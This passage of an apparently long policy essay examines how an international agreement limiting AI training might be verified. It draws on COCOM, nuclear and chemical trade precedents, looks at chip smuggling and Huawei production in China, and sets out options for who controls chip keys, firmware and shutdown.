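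The dispute did more damage in talks on biological weapons. After the Australia Group extended its controls to them in 1991, Brockmann writes, the group became a major point of contention in negotiations on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Those talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It objected mainly that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets, so the dispute over supply restrictions was at most one of several causes. Even so, it took up scarce time and goodwill in the negotiations.

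Opposition to export controls softened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control materials for weapons of mass destruction, and many countries have since adopted some version of the Australia Group's lists. But the complaint has returned, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on access to technology for "peaceful uses" in 2021, 2022 and 2024. China proposed them all, and no member of the Australia Group voted for any of them. Many governments read the resolutions as criticism of the supplier groups.

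China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) since 2004, so it doesn't object to every supplier group. It has much more influence in the NSG, where members decide by consensus, than over a group of American allies whose rules affect Chinese companies.

### COCOM and the visiting salesmen

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) is the closest precedent for today's chip controls. The United States and its allies set it up in November 1949 to limit sales of strategic goods to communist countries, and it ended in 1994. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, members probably never put their founding agreement in writing. They met in secret, made decisions unanimously and had no legal duty to follow them. Embargoed countries had no say in the decisions and could do nothing that would entitle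 them to an exemption.

Members could ask for exceptions, and computers accounted for 63% of the value of those approved in 1977. Members rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered that year, and the United States objected to 30 of the 31. French officials suspected that commercial rivalry motivated many of the decisions. Some complained that American firms could export through European subsidiaries while Washington delayed French sales of products containing American technology.

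Some of the exceptions came with inspections by the sellers. In 1971 the United States dropped its objection to the sale of two British computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The prime minister told Parliament that the contract would ensure that the institute used them only for peaceful purposes (Hansard (1971)). By the mid-1970s American policy was more specific. A memorandum in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) describes monthly visits by the seller's staff to some of the more powerful computers. The staff would confirm that each computer hadn't moved and was still doing the approved work, then report to the government that had licensed the sale.

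US officials took this approach when IBM proposed to sell Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, a booking system for up to 11 million travellers. A government task force looked for ways to stop the Soviet Union from using the computers for weapons research. *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (Ellsworth, 1975) passed on the task force's report.

The task force first considered changing the hardware. Weapons calculations need floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, but hotel bookings don't. IBM could have disabled it for about $50,000, but Soviet engineers could have restored it fairly easily. Slowing the arithmetic down would have cost about $3 million. The task force found no practical change to the processors that would prevent misuse.

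The task force recommended relying on people and records instead. IBM staff would work at the site for at least three years. Intourist would send the US embassy a monthly account of how the computer time had been used, countersigned by IBM. If officials suspected serious misuse and got no satisfactory explanation, IBM could withdraw its engineers and spare parts. But the task force saw no way to stop the KGB, the Soviet security service, from using the booking system to watch travellers, because that would look much like ordinary use.

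The task force also warned that safeguards only reduce the likelihood of misuse, so the risk grows with the number of sites. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of hiding serious misuse, the chance that at least one was hiding it would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Modern sensors and signed records would give inspectors far better evidence than a monthly timesheet, but the risk would still grow with the number of sites.

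Other buyers accepted similar terms when they badly wanted the machine. In 1987 India got permission to buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, though a less powerful model than it had requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says the computer remained under direct American security until 1994. China refused visits to its American supercomputers until June 1998, then agreed to visits to some of them under tight restrictions. Those visits could confirm a computer's location but not what it was computing.

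While the COCOM embargo was in force, the superpowers still agreed to limit nuclear tests and long-range missiles, and American inspectors moved to Votkinsk to check Soviet missiles. A country can therefore embargo a rival and still verify agreements with it. But the inspectors at Votkinsk had no part in deciding whether the Soviet Union could buy a computer. Inspectors for an agreement on AI training would have to examine the restricted goods themselves, which makes COCOM a less encouraging precedent than it first appears.

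### Separate inspectors, benefits and rules for suppliers

| | Nuclear trade | Chemical trade | COCOM | US chip controls in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides on sales** | Each supplier, under shared guidelines | Each supplier; many coordinate in the Australia Group | Members, unanimously | The US government |
| **Who checks use** | The IAEA | The OPCW | The seller, for some computers | Mostly companies, with audits for BIS |
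| **What buyers gain by accepting checks** | Access to reactors, fuel and other technology | Trade in chemicals that outsiders can't buy | One computer at a time | The chips in a particular licence |
| **What suppliers owe buyers** | A treaty commitment to share peaceful technology | A treaty limit on trade restrictions | Nothing beyond the contract | Nothing beyond the licence |
| **Whether the main rival helps set the rules** | Yes, the Soviet Union from the 1970s and China later | In the convention, but not in the Australia Group | No | No |

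The separate inspectorate probably matters most for limiting side information, because it gives suppliers a compliance finding without the evidence behind it. A promise of access addresses the risk that suppliers will cut buyers off. Such promises have been hard to enforce, as India found at Tarapur, but they gave buyers a standard by which to criticise suppliers, and suppliers felt obliged to answer. A Chinese company that loses access to American chips can't appeal to any comparable commitment.

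The nuclear regime also avoided the hardest case, in which one rival controls the supply of a technology and the other's use of it is fully inspected. The NPT doesn't require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards, so the United States and the Soviet Union used it mainly to restrain other countries. They checked each other through separate treaties that had nothing to do with trade. None of the other precedents discussed here covers this case either.

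*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares chip registries to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, power monitoring to its environmental sampling, and controls on chipmaking supplies to restrictions on enrichment. But it notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Nuclear suppliers did not agree on full-scope safeguards until 22 years after the NPT took effect, and AI governance may not have that long.

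### Chips in exchange for safeguards

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the best-known proposal to adapt this bargain. Its title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undermining these commitments. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to leading chips and AI models.

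O'Keefe expects the group to look at first like a new COCOM, with the United States and its allies coordinating export controls. Unlike COCOM, it would admit most countries that accepted the rules and have procedures to restrain its most powerful members. An international body would set standards, national regulators would apply them, and experts and other members would check compliance.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would track their most advanced chips and follow an international agency's safeguards, while non-members would lose access to such chips. The paper describes the American controls of October 2022 as the start of a de facto non-proliferation regime. The Chinese government would probably dislike that origin, because those controls targeted China and offered it no way to earn access.

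Sharing the benefits is difficult too. O'Keefe warns that a country might join, collect chips or model weights, and then leave with them. Renting out computing time or access to models would solve this, because members could stop providing either. But the recipient would then depend on its suppliers every day, which is the vulnerability that already worries hosts. O'Keefe suggests letting likely recipients help design the package from the start. That might at least produce fairer rules for cutting off their access.

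These proposals suit countries that want advanced chips but can't make them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", and CNAS (2025) favours building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A Gulf state could get a large data centre years earlier by accepting inspectors. However, CNAS also wants the safeguards to keep these countries from overtaking the United States in compute, so even a fully compliant partner would face a limit on how much compute it could have. The NPT did not limit how many power reactors a compliant buyer could have.

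### A rival that makes its own chips

There is already some evidence of how attractive China finds an offer of chips. An American rule of January 2026 capped sales of each eligible chip to China at half of that chip's total US sales. CNAS (2026) calculated that China could get almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips under this cap, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw a shift from blanket restrictions towards selective, conditional approval. But in June, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had not let the country's AI companies buy the chips Washington had approved.

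This was a poor test of a bargain like the NPT's. The United States set the conditions alone, an American agency would enforce them, and nothing prevented Washington from changing them. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes sales rules designed to keep America's total compute ahead. That goal makes sense for an exporter, but Beijing would hardly see a limit meant to keep it behind as a reward for good behaviour. Still, China's refusal of so many chips suggests that access alone won't persuade it to accept inspections.

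Extending the earlier illustration shows why. The host there stood to gain 4 from an agreement, after leaks, and to lose 20 from denial, so its limit was a 20% chance of denial. Suppose it also gets access to chips worth A, and that losing them after coming to rely on them costs twice as much as they were worth. It should then accept if the chance of denial, q, is no higher than:

q ≤ (4 + A)/(20 + 2A)

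If A is 10, the host accepts a chance of up to 35%. The limit stays below 50% however many chips the host gets, because it could also lose each chip it gains. A country with good chips of its own would value the imports less, so the offer would affect its decision less. If A is 2, the limit is 25%.

O'Keefe concedes that if China's effort to build an independent chip industry succeeds, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" unless China became a member. If China stayed out, it could supply chips to any member the group expelled. Even if it joined, the other members could not make it comply by threatening to cut off its chips, because it could make its own.

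*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an alternative, a treaty that the United States and China would lead together from the start. Inspectors would check that chips weren't doing prohibited training, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors couldn't verify. The treaty's technical body could also limit the numerical precision of chips to help distinguish AI from other work, a measure loosely similar to the plan to disable floating-point arithmetic at Intourist. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. Each country's reward for complying would be the other's restraint, which would still be valuable to a country that had learned to make chips.

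The Soviet Union's part in the nuclear regime suggests a smaller first step. It could build reactors without American help, but it helped write the trigger list of nuclear exports that require safeguards because it too wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China could similarly agree on which chip sales to third countries should require safeguards, and have an international body check them. They would gain experience with a shared inspectorate before either had to open its own data centres to inspection. But they would learn nothing about each other's training runs, and the United States would have to accept China as a fellow supplier while still refusing to sell it the best chips.

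## Whether the checks can bind both sides equally

A limit on training would have to cover every large stock of AI chips in both countries, whoever made them. The tracking that Congress is considering covers only exported chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Even a perfect system for tracking exports would therefore miss the US share and most of China's.

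### The chips that export tracking misses

Some of China's best chips were smuggled in, and their owners have no reason to install tracking software. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which is about as fast as the chips in the earlier example of a 100-day training run. That run needed 29,000 chips, so the smuggled stock has enough computing power for more than 20 such runs at once.

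Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. One starts from court cases and press reports about chips leaving legitimate channels, then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells. The two medians were fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but the combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected.

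Huawei's chips are also out of reach. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 total is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Almost all of them will probably stay in China. Shilov (2026) attributes the delay in Huawei's foreign sales to demand at home in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei's AI chip revenue could rise by at least 60% this year to $12 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

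Chinese developers may already be able to do large training runs without American chips. Meituan, a delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is technically plausible. If each accelerator were half as fast as an H100, as Huawei's newest chip is, the cluster would equal 25,000 H100s, close to the 29,000 in the example.

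Nvidia sells very little in China legally. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports that the company's filings describe it as effectively shut out of the Chinese data-centre market. In April, Lohn told a congressional commission that China had not yet bought any of the chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). American tools therefore have few new legal imports to track.

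### Do tighter controls hide more of China's compute?

The H20 ban of April 2025 suggests they can. China had legally imported H20s worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents before the ban. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July. Black-market demand appeared to fall when Washington lifted the ban, although it is unclear what happened after Beijing discouraged H20 purchases.

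A rough calculation shows that legal sales could greatly increase the share of China's new compute that American tools cover. The January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Suppose China bought a million H200s, which are about as fast as H100s but have better memory, and Washington could track them all. Leaving smuggling aside, American tools would cover about 53% of the compute China added that year. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would make up the rest. Without legal sales, the tools would cover none of China's new compute.

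But the percentage makes the situation look better than it is. In both cases, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents stay hidden, and a forbidden training run could use them. Legal sales would help an inspector only if they replaced chips that American tools can't detect. They might replace smuggled chips, but Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so its output probably wouldn't fall.

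Refusing to sell China finished chips makes more of its compute invisible to American tools, but restricting its access to memory and chipmaking equipment limits how much of that invisible compute it can build. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

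An agreement would need a way to count chips as they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked all new chips from production onwards, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. In China, inspectors would need access to SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, and to memory makers such as CXMT. US export law can't provide that access.

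### Who controls the keys, updates, data and off-switch

Wider coverage would make control of the tools more important. Someone has to issue the keys that identify chips, approve changes to their firmware and read the data. Someone may also be able to shut the chips down. The table shows what each side could do alone under four arrangements:

| Who controls the tools | Issue keys or change firmware | Read the data | Shut down the chips |
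|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | The company, or a government that can compel it | The company, or its government on demand | The company, if the firmware allows it |
| One government | That government | That government | That government |
| Two governments, with joint consent | Neither alone | Both, if each gets a copy | Neither can order it alone, but either could withhold a required renewal |
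| An international body | Neither, unless it controls the staff or the votes | The body, which gives members only its findings | Neither, unless it controls the staff or the votes |

Control by the manufacturer favours the government with power over it, which is Washington for Nvidia and Beijing for Huawei. That favours the supplier when chips are exported and the host when they are made domestically, since the host could press its own manufacturer to issue false identities. No single company could cover the United States either. Nvidia's software doesn't run on Google's own chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

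Control by one government is simpler, but the other side would be trusting its rival with everything.

Joint consent protects against secret changes much better. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, describes a device with two security processors, one from each bloc. Everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs don't match. A hidden function in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. A third country could also trust the device, as long as it didn't think the two blocs were colluding. The second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

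However, if a device locks when its processors' outputs differ, either side can stop it by changing its own processor's output. Expiring licences have the same weakness if both governments must renew them. If each government has an independent 10% chance of refusing in a given year, the chance that at least one refuses is 19% (1 − 0.9²), so requiring both signatures makes a shutdown more likely than requiring one.

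The parties could reverse the rule so that chips keep running unless both governments order a shutdown. Neither government could then disable the other's chips unilaterally, but one that cheated could block the shutdown of its own chips. Joint consent therefore works well for approving keys and firmware but poorly for imposing penalties. Penalties would have to come from outside the chips. For example, the other side could resume its own training.

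Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline set of rules to fall back on if the governments can't agree on an update. They compare these rules to a bill of rights. The rules could include the permanently allowed uses mentioned earlier.

An international body could do the jobs that neither government trusts the other to do. Aarne and Petrie propose that it set the design standard, keep a registry and supervise the factories, with at least one person from each bloc on site. It would distribute the finished devices at random, so that nobody who had tampered with a batch could arrange to buy it. It would also test about one device in 1,000. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one of them.

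The body's voting rules and staffing would matter as much as its technology. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan's nuclear authority partly because it would have had a Western majority, and China could object to an AI authority for the same reason. One compromise, which would not require a remote off-switch, would be to let the body read the data but report only its findings, and to require both governments to approve any new key or firmware.

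### Would Washington accept inspections at home?

Washington has given little sign that it would accept checks that bind both sides equally. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could "control or stifle AI", in the words of EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios had already warned against letting the dialogue with China drift towards global governance.

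These statements don't rule out a treaty between the two countries. The missile inspections at Votkinsk and Magna involved no world regulator, and according to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". But neither leader offered to let the other's inspectors in, and an American official who thinks regulation would stifle AI has reason to dislike a limit on training, no matter who checks it.

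Inspectors in the United States would have few companies to visit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But these companies have some of the most valuable commercial secrets, and four of them share the Pentagon's main cloud contract. A Chinese inspector who visited their data centres to check commercial training could come close to military work.

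Military computing would be even harder to open to inspection. Washington would probably want an exemption like the one it has from chemical weapons inspections, but a forbidden run could then move to a military site.

A small, equal exemption might work better. If each country could keep 5,000 chips away from inspectors, the example run would take about 19 months on those chips. The cap would have to apply to each country's total, because otherwise a country could link several exempt sites. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the military had only 5,000 chips.

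### Would Beijing open its data centres?

China's public position sounds more favourable to international rules. According to EconoTimes, Xi called in Shanghai in July 2026 for shared rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen for coordination with the United States on safety. But a government can support common standards without letting foreigners check whether it follows them, and Xi's statements don't mention access to data centres.

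China would find smuggled chips especially awkward to declare. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found Chinese computing projects worth $3.2 billion with ties to restricted Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews. The figure includes buildings and plans, so it doesn't show how many chips arrived. But the organisations involved include universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. If Beijing declared the chips, it would be admitting that institutions it controls had bought them in breach of American rules.

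Those purchases may not have broken Chinese law, since Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China. Suppliers and middlemen abroad have more to fear if the chips are declared. An agreement might need an amnesty, with the United States promising not to use declared serial numbers to prosecute suppliers or close smuggling routes. American investigators would be reluctant to give up that evidence, but without the promise, Chinese owners would have a strong reason not to declare those chips.

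Washington would also struggle to tell whether the list was complete. If Beijing declared 400,000 smuggled chips when the true total was a million, both figures would fall within Epoch AI's range. Estimates of China's whole stock aren't precise enough either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares an estimate based on supply, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with one based on the work Chinese companies do, about 2.8 million. These are surprisingly close, given how much guesswork went into the second, but they still differ by about 100,000, more than three times as many chips as the example run needs.

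### Different methods for each side

The two countries may not need the same tools. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring needed only about a 43% chance of catching a failed attempt. If the United States had a 50% chance of catching China and China had an 80% chance of catching the United States, both chances would be high enough. Each country could also choose the methods it trusted most. The United States might rely on satellites and counts at Chinese factories, while China might rely on traffic gateways and visits to the five big American companies.

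Researchers have already learned a lot about Chinese data centres from outside. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public sources to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power for computing and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The site has nearly three times the computing power needed for the example run, but American export tracking would miss it because it runs on Huawei's chips.

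In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) track more than 1,000 Chinese data-centre facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. They note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Outside observers can find many of the buildings but can't tell from the buildings alone what the chips inside are computing.

Unequal coverage can still leave a serious gap, because a cheat will use whatever chips the inspectors miss. Suppose the United States has 14.5 million H100-equivalents, or 72% of about 20 million worldwide, and China has 1.9 million. If inspectors missed 1% in each country, they would miss 145,000 in the United States and 19,000 in China. The missed American chips could do the 100-day run five times over, while the missed Chinese chips would need about five months to do it once.

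China's inspectors would have to account for 99.8% of American compute, and American inspectors for about 98.5% of China's, to leave fewer than 29,000 chips unchecked. Neither is realistic with present methods. A higher limit would be much easier to check. If the agreement banned only runs ten times as large, a cheat would need 290,000 chips for 100 days, which is about 2% of American compute or 15% of China's. The cheat would also have to connect those chips. A single site holding them all would need roughly 435 megawatts, at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, and would be very hard to hide from satellites.
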